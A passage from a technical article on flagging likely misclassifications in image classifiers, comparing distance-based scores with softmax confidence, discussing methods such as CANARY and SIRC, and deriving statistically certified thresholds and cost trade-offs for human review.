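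Their own method, RED, had higher average precision than both. It starts from confidence and learns a correction from earlier predictions, giving more weight to examples with similar inputs and softmax outputs. Its average precision on CIFAR-10 was 49.9% with VGG16 and 52.5% with the Wide Residual Network. Similarity to known examples can therefore improve on confidence alone, but RED also learns from labelled errors, and distance to the average of correct examples cannot.

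Distance has a more consistent advantage when the images belong to classes that were absent from training. When Jaeger and colleagues gave their CIFAR-10 Vision Transformer images from CIFAR-100, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.982, compared with 0.972 for confidence. In the two-class example of *Multidimensional Uncertainty Quantification via Optimal Transport*, the better of the two scores also changed when the task changed from finding errors to finding unfamiliar inputs. However, *Typicalness-Aware Learning for Failure Detection* (2024) found that methods designed to detect unfamiliar inputs were poorly suited to detecting failures in general.

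## Combining distance with confidence

In *ShiftGuard*, adding centroid distance to confidence by logistic regression made error detection worse. Other ways of combining the two do better, though the gains are mostly small. How much distance can help depends on what information it provides that confidence does not, which follows partly from how the last layer computes its class scores.

### What distance repeats

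Under neural collapse, softmax confidence largely compares an image's distances to the class means. In the simplest case, the last layer uses each class mean μₖ as a weight vector and has no biases, and the means are equally long. The class score for penultimate features h is then

μₖ·h = −½‖h − μₖ‖² + ½‖h‖² + ½‖μₖ‖²

The last two terms are the same for every class, so they cancel in the softmax. *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning* (2017) applies the same algebra in reverse, using negative squared distances to class means as the class scores and showing that they are equivalent to a linear layer with weights 2μₖ and biases −‖μₖ‖². With these biases, the means can differ in length. Most trained networks meet such conditions only roughly, since neural collapse is rarely complete.

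To see what distance adds, take two classes with means at (2, 0) and (−2, 0), and use these means as the weights:

| Features | Softmax confidence | Distance to the predicted class's mean |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.982 | 1 |
| (3, 0) | 0.999994 | 1 |
| (2, 0) | 0.9997 | 0 |
| (2, 3) | 0.9997 | 3 |

The images at (1, 0) and (3, 0) are equally far from the mean, but the second is much less likely to be misclassified because it lies on the side away from the other class. Distance wrongly gives both the same score, while confidence is higher for the second. The images at (2, 0) and (2, 3) have the same confidence and differ only in the second feature, which does not separate the classes. Distance can add information to confidence only through this kind of variation.

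In *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, Shin and Kim (2026) make a related argument for networks with many classes. Their main network, the Vision Transformer ViT-B/16, has 768 penultimate features and 1,000 class scores, so the scores together may preserve everything in the features. Confidence still reduces those scores to one number. Around any given image, small changes to the features along one direction affect confidence, while small changes along the other 767 barely change it. The same is true of any single score, including distance, so the argument shows only that another score could add information. Shin and Kim treat this possibility as a necessary condition and turn to experiments.

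### How CANARY works

Their method, CANARY, replaces the class centroid with individual examples and tries to remove the part of the distance that confidence already covers. It needs no retraining and has five steps:

1. Run the training images through the network and keep the penultimate features of those it classifies correctly.
2. Find the 512 directions in which these features vary most, called the principal components, and remove them. If the columns of V are these directions and μ is the mean of all the kept features, the remainder, or residual, is r = (I − VVᵀ)(h − μ). For ViT-B/16, it has 256 dimensions.
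3. For a new image, measure the distance from its residual to the 100th nearest residual among the kept images of the predicted class.
4. Convert this distance to a percentile sᵣ, the share of correctly classified validation images with a larger distance. Convert confidence to a percentile sₘ in the same way, so that a low value of either is suspicious.
5. Combine the two as S = w ln sₘ + (1 − w) ln sᵣ, and flag the images with the lowest S. Choose the weight w that gives the highest AUROC on ordinary validation images.

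Suppose an image's confidence is at the 90th percentile of correct predictions, but its residual distance is larger than that of 99% of them. With w = 0.95, CANARY ranks it level with an image that has a median residual distance and a confidence at the 73rd percentile. With w = 0.70, the first image drops to the level of the 17th percentile. The weight therefore determines whether an unusual residual slightly lowers a confident prediction in the ranking or overrules the confidence. (An implementation also needs a small minimum for sᵣ, because an image farther out than every validation image has a percentile of 0, which has no finite logarithm.)

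Converting confidences to percentiles spreads out the values that were crowded near 1 in *ShiftGuard*. Unlike logistic regression, tuning w by AUROC optimizes the ranking directly.

### Which parts of the distance matter

Shin and Kim varied three parts of the method separately: the directions to remove, the distance formula, and the examples to compare with. When they used distance alone on ViT-B/16, the choice of examples mattered most. Comparing an image with examples of its predicted class rather than all classes raised the AUROC by 5.6 percentage points. The choice of directions made a difference of 2.1 points, and the distance formula made a difference of 1.5.

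When Shin and Kim combined distance with confidence, the 5.6-point advantage of class-specific distance shrank to about 0.2 points. They call this conditional redundancy: class-specific distance detects errors better mainly because it measures how well an image fits its class, which confidence already measures. Some of the shrinkage is inevitable because the tuned weight on confidence is 0.95 for this network, so differences between distances have little effect on the combined score. But tuning would have given distance more weight if it had added much new information, so redundancy remains the best explanation.

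Class-specific examples are still the safer choice. On ImageNet-A, a set of unusually hard photographs, they improved on confidence for every network tested. Examples from all classes helped less, and for ViT-B/16 they made the ranking worse.

The evidence for removing principal components is weaker. Shin and Kim argue that a distance can avoid redundancy only if one removes them, but in their own tests the number removed hardly mattered. On Swin-B, another transformer, the combined AUROC changed by less than 0.001 as they raised the number from 0 to 512, while CANARY's gain over confidence was about 0.008. A plain nearest-neighbour distance with nothing removed would therefore have done almost as well. The main benefit of removing components appears to be lower storage, since it reduces each ViT-B/16 reference image from 768 numbers to 256.

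### What CANARY gains

Shin and Kim tested five pretrained networks on the thousand classes of ImageNet. They tuned w on ordinary validation images and then used 77 sets of altered or unusual images. Of these, 75 contain the same photographs with 15 kinds of damage, such as noise and blur, at five strengths. The other two are ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R, which contains artistic and other renditions of the classes. The table gives the AUROC of confidence on the ordinary images, the tuned weight, and the average AUROC of both scores over the 77 sets:

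| Network | Confidence, ordinary images | Weight on confidence | Confidence, altered images | CANARY, altered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.8783 | 0.95 | 0.8537 | 0.8545 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.8757 | 0.95 | 0.8389 | 0.8401 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.8714 | 0.80 | 0.8531 | 0.8576 |
| Swin-B | 0.8607 | 0.80 | 0.8298 | 0.8377 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.8482 | 0.70 | 0.8318 | 0.8406 |

Across all five networks, CANARY matched or beat confidence in 382 of 385 conditions on excess AURC (the AURC minus that of a perfect ranking of the same predictions). On AUROC, it did so in 379, and the largest loss was 0.0002. These counts overstate the evidence somewhat, because the damaged sets are versions of the same photographs, not independent tests. But they show that a small, tuned weight can prevent the kind of harm that distance caused in *ShiftGuard*.

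The gains are small. On ViT-B/16, CANARY raises AUROC by 0.0008, so it correctly orders eight more pairs in every 10,000. The largest average AUROC gain is 0.0088, on EfficientNet-B4. AURC on that model fell by 0.0095, or about one fewer error per 100 accepted predictions, averaged over all levels of coverage. On ViT-B/16, the reduction is about four errors per 10,000.

CANARY helps more when confidence is worse at ranking errors. Shin and Kim checked this with two versions of ViT-B/16 that differ only in their fine-tuning. The gain was 0.08 percentage points for the version whose confidence had an AUROC of 0.8783 on ordinary images, and 0.42 for the version with 0.8651. They call the pattern a headroom law, although it is a trend across nine networks with no derivation.

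The two networks trained on CIFAR-100 are more similar to those Sikar and colleagues studied, and their residuals contain almost no information about errors: residual distance alone had an AUROC of 0.55 to 0.57, compared with about 0.75 on ViT-B/16. On damaged CIFAR-100 images, CANARY raised the AUROC from 0.7915 to 0.7959 for a ResNet-18 and from 0.7871 to 0.7882 for a wide residual network. For the wide residual network, plain Mahalanobis distance had a higher AUROC than both, at 0.7932.

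On ViT-B/16, by contrast, Mahalanobis distance alone had an average AUROC of 0.423 over the 77 sets, which is worse than chance. Scaling the features to equal length, as Müller and Hein recommend, raised this only to 0.456. With the same network, however, Mahalanobis distance reached 0.800 on ObjectNet, a separate set of photographs of everyday objects, where confidence reached 0.822. The formula alone can hardly explain such a large difference, so 0.423 is not a typical result for Mahalanobis distance. But it shows that replacing confidence with a distance tested on only one kind of image is risky.

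### SIRC: keeping the order of confidence

An earlier method limits the harm by design. Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, wanted to catch images of unknown classes without getting worse at finding ordinary errors. Their method, SIRC, combines the softmax confidence p with a second score s that is lower for unfamiliar images:

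C = −(1 − p) × (1 + exp(−(s − a)/σ))

σ is the standard deviation of s on ordinary images, and a is three standard deviations below the mean of s. Images with the lowest C are the most suspicious. When s is average, the second factor is 1.05, so C is almost the same as confidence. The factor rises to 2 when s is three standard deviations below the mean and to 8.4 when it is five below. Within one standard deviation of the mean, the factor varies only from 1.14 to 1.02, so C ranks most ordinary images roughly by confidence.

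Xia and Bouganis used two versions of s that ignore the predicted class: the sum of the absolute values of the features, and the negative length of the residual. On a ResNet-50 trained on 200 ImageNet classes, neither could detect ordinary errors, with an AUROC of about 0.48 each. Confidence alone had an AUROC of 0.904 on this task, and SIRC's was less than 0.2 percentage points lower. But SIRC with the residual version was better at separating unfamiliar images from correct predictions, raising the average AUROC from 0.910 to 0.926.

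When Shin and Kim tested the residual version on their five networks, it did worse than confidence more often than CANARY did. It matched or beat confidence in 289 of the 385 conditions by excess AURC, and its largest loss of AUROC was 0.039. On ResNet-50, it scored slightly higher than CANARY, at 0.8407 against 0.8401. Some of the difference may be because CANARY tunes its weight on labelled errors, while SIRC's standard settings do not use them.

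### Using misclassified examples as well

A centroid shows where correct predictions lie, but a region with many correct predictions can also contain many errors. *Know When to Abstain* (Heng and Soh, 2025) starts from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result on choosing between two hypotheses. The lemma implies that the best score is the ratio p_c(x)/p_w(x), where p_c is the density of correctly classified inputs and p_w is the density of misclassified ones. Distance to correct examples can estimate only p_c.

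They therefore compute the Mahalanobis distance twice, once from the class means of correctly classified training images and once from those of misclassified ones, and use the difference. They then add the margin, the gap between the highest and second-highest class scores, with a weight that keeps the two terms similar in size. The table gives the AURC on ordinary ImageNet images for EVA, a network trained on labelled classes, and for a version of CLIP, a network that matches images to written descriptions.

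| Score | EVA | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.0332 | 0.0908 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.0401 | 0.1130 |
| SIRC | 0.0368 | 0.1630 |
| Difference of two distances | 0.0256 | 0.0500 |
| Margin | 0.0233 | 0.0483 |
| Margin + difference | 0.0226 | 0.0413 |

On both networks, distance is a worse score than confidence, but it becomes a better one when it takes misclassified images into account. The margin is better still, and adding the difference of distances to it reduces the AURC by a further 3% for EVA and 14% for CLIP. Shin and Kim did not include the margin among their 19 comparison methods. The margin needs no stored examples or labels, so it may be a simpler way to get some of CANARY's gain, particularly on networks whose confidence ranks errors poorly.

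These results also show that SIRC can do harm. It may do poorly on CLIP because the confidences are close together. If 1 − p is almost the same for every image, even a factor between 1.02 and 1.14 can change the order of the images.

Heng and Soh's method needs labelled errors, and an accurate network may make too few. Sikar and colleagues' CIFAR-10 transformer made only about 250 errors on its training images, or 25 per class. The number of reference images also matters. In a nearest-neighbour variant for CLIP, using 0.1% of the labelled images, about one per class, gave an AURC of 0.0481, practically the same as the margin alone. Using 10% lowered it to 0.0417.

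### Errors that look typical

Shin and Kim acknowledge that CANARY, like centroid distance, cannot detect an error whose features are typical of the wrong class. They consider such errors only part of the hard cases, because CANARY still outperformed confidence on ImageNet-A. The improvement was small, with AUROC rising from 0.684 to 0.687 on ViT-B/16 and from 0.624 to 0.640 on EfficientNet-B4, so most of the difficulty remained. Detecting errors whose features are typical of the wrong class requires information from outside the classifier's features, such as the predictions of a second network that makes different mistakes.

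### When to add a distance term

The margin is worth testing first because it uses only the class scores. A distance term is more likely to help if confidence ranks errors poorly on validation images, or if the images in use will vary more than those in training. It adds little computing time. On a desktop graphics card, CANARY adds about 50 microseconds for a single image, or less than 2 per image in batches. Its reference examples for ViT-B/16 take up about 0.6 gigabytes, whereas a centroid check stores one vector per class. Maintaining the check is the larger burden, because any retraining of the network changes the features and requires new reference examples, percentiles and weights.

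One can test whether distance does harm by splitting the labelled validation images into two parts. The first part is for computing the percentiles and choosing w. The candidates should include w = 1, which is confidence alone, so that tuning can give distance no weight. The second part is for comparing the combined score with confidence alone, by AURC and by the number of accepted errors at the intended coverage. Using the same images for both steps would favour the combined score, because w would have been chosen to perform well on them.

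Bootstrapping the second part, as in *ShiftGuard*, gives an interval for the difference and shows how far to trust the comparison. An interval that includes zero does not prove that the distance term is harmless. One should decide beforehand how large a loss is acceptable, and keep the distance term only if the interval rules out a larger one and the likely gain justifies the work.

Small validation sets can detect serious harm but not small gains. With 10,000 test images, the interval for the loss of 0.042 in *ShiftGuard* was about ±0.007. With 1,000 images, it would be roughly three times as wide, but still narrow enough to show the loss. A gain of a few thousandths would be harder to confirm, although the interval is narrower when w is close to 1 and the two rankings are nearly the same. If the gain is too small to measure on the available images, confidence or the margin alone is the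 better choice.

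## Choosing the threshold

A score ranks predictions by how suspicious they are, and a threshold determines which ones to flag. Sikar and colleagues' smallest-error rule sets the threshold for each class at the distance of the nearest known error. Their published thresholds cannot be used in deployment because they are based on distances to the centroid of the true class, which is unknown at that point. One can apply the rule to predicted-class distances instead, but it has a statistical weakness regardless of which centroid or score is used.

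### The nearest error as an estimate

No known error lies inside the smallest-error threshold, but future errors can. Suppose that n calibration errors and the next error in the same class are exchangeable, meaning that every order of their n + 1 distances is equally likely. Each error is then equally likely to be the nearest to the centroid, so the next error falls below the threshold and goes unflagged with probability 1/(n + 1).

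This probability is an average over all the calibration sets one might have collected, and a particular set can be unlucky. More than a share α of future errors will escape only if none of the n calibration errors comes from the nearest share α of all errors, which has probability (1 − α)ⁿ. The table gives both probabilities for 3, 33 and 270 errors. These are the numbers of misclassified zeros in the MNIST test set, zeros in the training set and eights in the training set. (The counts are by correct digit. A deployed check would need them by predicted digit.)

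| Calibration errors | Chance that the next error escapes | Chance that more than 5% of errors escape | Share that may escape, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 86% | up to 63% |
| 33 | 2.9% | 18% | up to 8.7% |
| 59 | 1.7% | 4.8% | up to 5.0% |
| 270 | 0.4% | below 0.001% | up to 1.1% |

A threshold set from calibration errors needs at least 59 of them to give 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 5% of errors. With fewer, even the strictest threshold they can supply does not give that confidence, because 59 is the smallest n for which 0.95ⁿ is below 0.05. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)* (Tong, Feng and Li, 2016) derives this minimum for classifiers that must keep one kind of mistake rare, such as telling a cancer patient that nothing is wrong.

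The published MNIST distances allow a rough test of this reasoning, because it also applies to true-class distances. If a class has n training errors and m test errors, the error nearest the centroid is a test error with probability m/(n + m). This is 12/124, or about 10%, for the threes and 17/51, or 33%, for the sixes. Adding these probabilities over the ten digits gives an expected 1.6 classes in which a test error lies inside the training threshold. The actual number is three (the threes, fours and nines), a difference that chance could easily explain. The claim that predictions below the threshold would be 100% accurate was therefore unlikely to hold for the first 10,000 new images.

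The threshold also depends on how many errors the calibration set contains. Adding images to the set can lower the smallest distance but never raise it, so the check tends to flag more predictions with a larger set, even though the network has not changed. For the same reason, a class with few errors tends to get a lenient threshold.

The more accurate a network is, the more labelled images it takes to collect 59 errors per class. The 1,000 calibration images in *ShiftGuard* include 81 errors, or about eight per class, so the next error has an 11% chance of going unflagged. The network that made these errors has a test error rate of 7.08%, so collecting 590 would take about 8,300 labelled images. At the MNIST network's error rate of 1.62%, it would take about 36,000. Both figures assume that errors are spread evenly across the ten classes, which they are not.

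### Training errors and wrong labels

Sikar and colleagues set their thresholds using training errors, which are plentiful but not exchangeable with errors on new images. Training adjusts the weights to reduce errors on the training images, so the remaining errors are the ones it could not remove. On CIFAR-10, the figures in the 2025 paper imply that the Vision Transformer misclassified about 0.5% of the training images, compared with 1.3% of the test images. A network that fits its training set perfectly has no training errors, so the rule gives no threshold.

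The remaining training errors probably also lie farther from the centroids of their predicted classes than errors on new images do. Even when training fails to correct an error, it raises the probability of the correct class, which moves the output away from the wrong class's centroid. A threshold set from training errors would then be too lenient. The MNIST network had similar error rates on training and test images (1.54% and 1.62%), so the bias should be smaller for that network.

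Wrong labels push the threshold in the other direction. Suppose a clear picture of a seven is labelled 1. The network correctly predicts seven, but the calibration counts this as an error, even though the image lies as close to the centroid of the sevens as an ordinary seven. If its distance is a random draw from those of correct predictions, a threshold at that distance accepts only half of the correct sevens on average. With m such images, the smallest of their distances sets the threshold, and the average share accepted drops to 1/(m + 1). If one label in 1,000 is wrong, a class of 6,000 images contains about six mislabelled ones, and the check would accept on average one correct prediction in seven. People mislabel ambiguous pictures more often than clear ones, so the real effect may be smaller.

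Taking a low quantile of the error distances limits this damage. In place of the smallest distance, one uses the k-th smallest, and the next error then escapes with probability k/(n + 1). The order-statistic formula of Tong and colleagues, turned round so that small distances are the dangerous ones, gives the chance that more than a share α of errors escape:

P = Σ C(n, j) αʲ (1 − α)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from j = 0 to k − 1

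Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j errors out of n. The threshold is the kth smallest distance, where k is the largest value for which P is at most the accepted risk. With 270 errors, α = 0.05 and an accepted risk of 5%, k is 8. One mislabelled picture can then move the threshold by only one place in the ranking of distances, and moving it inward makes the check stricter, so the guarantee for real errors still holds. With 59 errors, only the smallest distance meets the condition, so a single mislabelled picture can set the threshold.

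The 5% quantile itself, which for 270 errors is about the thirteenth smallest distance, is an unreliable threshold. Tong and colleagues tried the equivalent on 1,000 simulated datasets, choosing each threshold so that the observed error rate was no more than 5%. Only about half of the resulting classifiers had a true error rate below 5%, because the observed rate is about as likely to be too low as too high. Choosing the threshold by five-fold cross-validation did no better.

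### Sweeping the threshold from 0.80 to 0.05

In their 2025 paper, Sikar and colleagues lower a single threshold on predicted-class distance from 0.80 to 0.05 for all classes. The text calls the results test accuracy, but the caption and the totals of 60,000 and 50,000 images show that they come from the training sets. The number of images at each distance gives the number of flags:

| Threshold | MNIST images flagged | CIFAR-10 images flagged |
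|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 76 (0.1%) | 5 (0.01%) |
| 0.50 | 806 (1.3%) | 88 (0.2%) |
| 0.30 | 1,681 (2.8%) | 178 (0.4%) |
| 0.10 | 3,648 (6.1%) | 399 (0.8%) |
| 0.05 | 4,944 (8.2%) | 577 (1.2%) |

(For CIFAR-10, one table in the paper prints 19,423 images within 0.05. The text has 49,423, and only that number fits the total.)

On MNIST, lowering the threshold from 0.80 to 0.05 reduces the error rate among accepted predictions from 1.54% to 0.16%. At 0.05, the check flags 839 of the 926 errors (91%), but it also flags 4,105 correct predictions, so about five in six flags are false alarms.

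Images flagged at high thresholds are the most likely to be errors. At a threshold of 0.70, 50 of the 76 flagged images are errors. Lowering the threshold to 0.05 flags another 4,868 images, of which 789, about one in six, are errors. At 0.50 the check flags only 806 images, so it misses at least 120 errors even if every flagged image is an error.

On CIFAR-10, a threshold of 0.05 raises the ratio of correct to incorrect classifications among accepted images from 197:1 to 536:1. These ratios imply that the number of accepted errors falls from about 253 to about 92, so the threshold catches about 160 errors, or 64%. Roughly seven in ten flags are false alarms. The error rate among accepted images falls from 0.51% to 0.19%. This is close to the final rate on MNIST, but the check flags only a seventh as large a share of the images on CIFAR-10 as on MNIST.

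The same threshold catches 91% of one network's errors but 64% of the transformer's. More than a third of the transformer's errors have outputs so confident that they lie within 0.05 of the wrong centroid. A threshold that works for one network may not suit another, so each network needs its own, set on labelled images. The CIFAR-10 figures need particular caution because the network misclassifies new images about two and a half times as often as training images.

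### Bounding the accepted error rate

Someone who acts on a classifier's accepted predictions often needs to know what fraction of them are wrong, rather than what share of all errors the threshold catches. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) choose the threshold so that the error rate among accepted predictions stays below a target with high probability. Their method works with any score that ranks predictions, including centroid distance.

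It uses an upper limit that statisticians call the one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound. If a threshold accepts m calibration images and k of them are errors, the bound is the rate b that solves

Σ C(m, j) bʲ (1 − b)ᵐ⁻ʲ = δ, summed from j = 0 to k

The left side is the probability of seeing k or fewer errors if the true error rate were b. If the true rate were above b, this probability would be less than δ, so we can rule out such rates at confidence 1 − δ. When k = 0, the equation gives b = 1 − δ^(1/m). At 95% confidence, the error rate is below 3.0% if 100 accepted images contain no errors, and below 1.0% if 300 contain none.

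The error rate among accepted predictions is much easier to bound than the share of errors missed, because correct predictions also count as evidence. The network misclassified three of the 980 zeros in the MNIST test set. With only three errors to go on, a threshold set at the smallest distance among them could still miss up to 63% of future errors. But three errors in 980 show, at 95% confidence, that the error rate for zeros is below 0.8% even if no predictions are flagged.

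The bound holds for one threshold fixed in advance. Anyone who tries many thresholds on the same images will sometimes choose one that passes only by chance. Geifman and El-Yaniv find the threshold by binary search, halving the range each time, so 5,000 calibration images require at most 13 thresholds. They divide δ by this maximum, which keeps the total risk of a wrong bound below δ. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) uses the same procedure to decide which matches between molecules and mass spectra to accept.

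Geifman and El-Yaniv tried setting thresholds for target error rates on CIFAR-10, using softmax confidence and a VGG-16 network that was 93.54% accurate. With δ = 0.001, they set the thresholds on half of the 10,000 held-out images and tested them on the other half. For a target of 1%, the chosen threshold accepted 78.6% of the test images, with an error rate of 0.92%. For 2% it accepted 84.7%, with an error rate of 1.49%, and for 5% it accepted 96.0%, with an error rate of 4.86%.

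However, the published counts do not support the published guarantee of 0.99% for the first threshold. That threshold accepted about 3,911 calibration images with about 31 errors. For those counts, the equation gives a bound of about 1.3% at 99.9% confidence, or about 1.5% after dividing δ by 13. The test result still met the target, but a valid guarantee of 1% would have required accepting fewer images.

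Dividing δ by the number of rules tried is the Bonferroni correction, which is not always necessary. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) proves one guarantee with the correction and another without it, for a single rule chosen on separate development data and then certified on the calibration set. The second option requires extra labelled images but leaves δ undivided. *Certified by Abstention* (2026) covers thresholds placed at the score of a calibration example, as in the smallest-error rule. The bound remains valid if one fixes the candidate ranks beforehand and leaves that example out of the count. *Symmetry-Aware Likelihood-Orbit Aggregation for Selective Left-Right Claim Verification* (2026) scans many thresholds with uncorrected bounds, acknowledges that this gives up the guarantee, and relies on held-out data to see how the thresholds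 perform.

Some methods guarantee only that the accepted error rate meets the target on average over calibration sets, like the 1/(n + 1) above. *LEC* (2025) derives such a threshold for exchangeable data. The accepted error rate can rise as the threshold gets stricter. In the ten-picture example at the start, it rose from 11.1% to 14.3% when the check rejected pictures 9 and 8, which were both classified correctly. Proofs that assume a steady fall therefore do not apply. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) handles this by limiting how much any single image can affect the procedure's result. An average guarantee may be enough for someone who recalibrates often, but someone who keeps one threshold for a year depends more on the calibration set used to choose it than on the average over other sets.

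### Certified coverage in ShiftGuard

For *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati computed bounds for centroid distance and softmax confidence on the same network. The comparison covered 315 rules, combining five scores, 21 candidate thresholds for each score and three calibration set sizes. For all the bounds to hold at once with 95% confidence, each rule had to pass at δ = 0.05/315 ≈ 0.00016.

With 1,000 calibration images and a target error rate of 5%, the best certified confidence threshold accepted 845 images, of which 15 (1.8%) were errors. The upper bound on the error rate would be about 2.7% without correction, and correcting for 315 rules raises it to 4.04%, still below the target. On the test set, this threshold accepted 8,480 images with an error rate of 2.06%. This is well below 5% because the guarantee has to allow for the small number of calibration images and the large number of rules.

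The table shows the share of test images that each score could accept with a certified threshold:

| Target | Score | 250 calibration images | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Confidence | 70.79% | 80.36% | 84.80% |
| 5% | Distance | none | none | 61.96% |
| 10% | Confidence | 88.61% | 93.65% | 93.65% |
| 10% | Distance | 71.82% | 84.98% | 89.33% |

The network's overall error rate was 7.08%, so accepting every prediction would have met the 10% target on the test set. The 5% target is therefore more informative. At that target, using distance instead of confidence lowers coverage by 23 percentage points, even with 1,000 images.

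Distance fails with 250 calibration images because the bound allows at most one error. At the corrected level, a threshold can meet the 5% target only if it accepts at least 171 calibration images with no errors, or at least 220 with one. Two errors would require more than 250 images. Of the 70% of test images that distance ranks most trusted, 2.24% are misclassified, so accepting 70% of the calibration images, or 175, would include about four errors on average.

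Luck also helped the confidence score at this size. A threshold that accepts 71% of 250 images accepts about 177, and to pass, it must have accepted no errors. The test error rate at 70% coverage is 0.61%, so the chance of accepting 177 images without an error is about one in three. With another 250 images, confidence could easily have failed to get a certificate as well. A smaller family of rules would have helped both scores, because a single rule fixed in advance needs only 59 accepted images without an error.

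All of these bounds assume that future images come from the same source as the calibration images. They limit the error rate over many accepted predictions, not the chance that any particular prediction is wrong.

### One threshold or one per class

The sweep used one threshold for all classes, while the smallest-error rule uses a separate one for each class. There is a good case for separate thresholds, because typical distances differ between classes. The average correctly classified six in the MNIST training set lies 0.015 from its centroid, while the average eight lies at 0.062, so a common threshold of 0.05 would withhold many correct eights. But eights are also harder to classify, with a training error rate of 4.6% compared with 0.6% for zeros, so withholding more of them is partly justified.

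If all errors are equally serious, the best thresholds are the distances at which a prediction is equally likely to be wrong in every class. Suppose the thresholds for eights and zeros are both 0.10, and at that distance a predicted eight is wrong one time in ten and a predicted zero one time in five. Moving the zeros' threshold inward and the eights' outward would then catch more errors with the same number of flags. The smallest-error rule is not designed to equalize these probabilities. Its thresholds depend on each class's nearest error, and so largely on how many errors happen to be in the sample.

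Setting a separate threshold for each class requires many labeled images. Splitting 1,000 calibration images among ten classes leaves about 100 for each. To certify an error rate of at most 5% among accepted images for all ten classes at once, with 95% confidence overall and the thresholds fixed in advance, each threshold must accept at least 104 images without an error. A class with 100 images cannot pass, however good the score. A single threshold for all classes could pass with 59 accepted images in total, if none were misclassified.

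A compromise is to rescale the distances by class and then use one threshold. CANARY converts each distance to a percentile among the correct predictions of the same class. This requires only correct examples, which are plentiful. A single threshold on the percentile then flags the same share of correct predictions in every class, and one can set it using the errors from all classes together. This corrects for centroids at different depths inside their corners but not for different error rates, so classes with many errors may still justify their own thresholds once there are enough labels.

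Sikar and colleagues propose the Misclassification Likelihood Matrix partly as a guide to setting thresholds. To fill it, they corrupted the 10,000 MNIST test images in 12 ways, each at 10 strengths, giving 1.21 million images including the originals.

An ordinary confusion matrix counts how often the network mistook each digit for another, so the entry for a mistake that never occurred is zero. The new matrix has a positive value for every pair of different digits. For example, it shows that mistaking a 0 for a 1 is unlikely but possible, which is useful when a rare mistake would be serious.

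As a basis for thresholds, however, the matrix has the same weakness as the smallest-error rule, because each entry depends only on the one image nearest the other digit's centroid. A pair of digits with a single very confident mistake can score as high as a pair with hundreds. This may be why the matrix gives no high value to nines mistaken for sevens, the most common confusion of nines in the undamaged test set. Scaling the rows also hides how often the network misclassifies each digit. The rows for zero and eight both sum to one, although the network misclassified eights about eight times as often as zeros in training. The rows also group images by their correct digit, although a deployed threshold applies to the predicted one. Counting calibration errors by predicted class shows more directly which classes need a stricter threshold, and adding a small constant to every count avoids zeros.

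### Weighing missed errors against reviews

In the end, Sikar and colleagues leave the threshold to experts in the field of use, who can weigh the stakes against the time that human judgement takes. If the experts can put numbers on both, they can apply Chow's rule to observed error shares. They lower the threshold step by step, and stop when the share of errors among the newly flagged images falls below the cost of a review divided by the cost of a missed error. (This assumes that the reviewer always finds the right answer.)

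With the costs from the first section, 100 for a missed error and 10 for a review, the stopping point is 10%. Applied to the 10,000 test images of *ShiftGuard*, these costs give the following totals:

| Coverage | Reviews | Errors missed, confidence | Cost, confidence | Errors missed, distance | Cost, distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 708 | 70,800 | 708 | 70,800 |
| 90% | 1,000 | 283 | 38,300 | 461 | 56,100 |
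| 80% | 2,000 | 98 | 29,800 | 269 | 46,900 |
| 70% | 3,000 | 43 | 34,300 | 157 | 45,700 |
| 50% | 5,000 | 8 | 50,800 | 48 | 54,800 |

With confidence, accepting 80% of predictions has the lowest total cost of these options. Going from 90% to 80% coverage catches 185 errors with 1,000 more reviews, well above the one in ten needed to justify them, but the next 1,000 reviews catch only 55. With distance, lowering coverage to 70% is worthwhile because more errors remain among the trusted predictions. The total cost is then still about 50% higher than the lowest cost with confidence, and higher even than with a poorly chosen confidence threshold at 90% coverage.

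The same arithmetic applies to the MNIST sweep. Moving the threshold from 0.70 to 0.05 catches one more error for about every six additional flags, so it is worthwhile only if a review costs less than about 16% of what a missed error costs. Reviewers also make mistakes. If they overlook one error in ten, the cost of accepting the most confident 80% of predictions rises from 29,800 to 35,900, which is still the lowest in the table.

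When some errors are worse than others, each predicted class should have its own threshold. Sikar and colleagues give the example of a malignant tumour classified as benign, which can delay treatment with fatal results, while the opposite mistake leads to anxiety and unnecessary procedures. Since the check can use only the predicted class, the stricter threshold should apply to predictions of "benign". If a review costs 10, a missed malignant tumour 10,000 and a false alarm 200, one should flag a "benign" prediction when its probability of being wrong exceeds 0.1%, and a "malignant" prediction only when that probability exceeds 5%.

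Such numbers are often hard to justify. Geifman and El-Yaniv ask what the right cost would be for an autopilot that hands control back to the driver, and prefer to start from a target error rate. One can also start from the number of predictions that staff have time to review. If they can review 1,000 of every 60,000 pictures, the threshold for the MNIST network would lie between 0.4 and 0.5. One can find this threshold from the distances of a sample of recent unlabelled pictures, but still needs labelled pictures to estimate how many errors remain among the unreviewed predictions.

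## Using the flag on unfamiliar or altered images

The thresholds discussed so far are all set using labelled images similar to those the classifier is expected to receive, but in use it also receives other kinds. Some belong to none of its classes, like a letter given to a digit classifier. Others show a known class under changed conditions, such as blur, bad weather or a different camera. Sometimes a person has deliberately altered an image to make the classifier fail.

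The check should flag every image of an unknown class, because the network cannot classify it correctly. Altered images of known classes need different treatment, because a blurry dog is still a dog, as Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) point out in *OpenOOD v1.5*. If the network recognises the dog, a flag is a false alarm, however unusual the picture looks.

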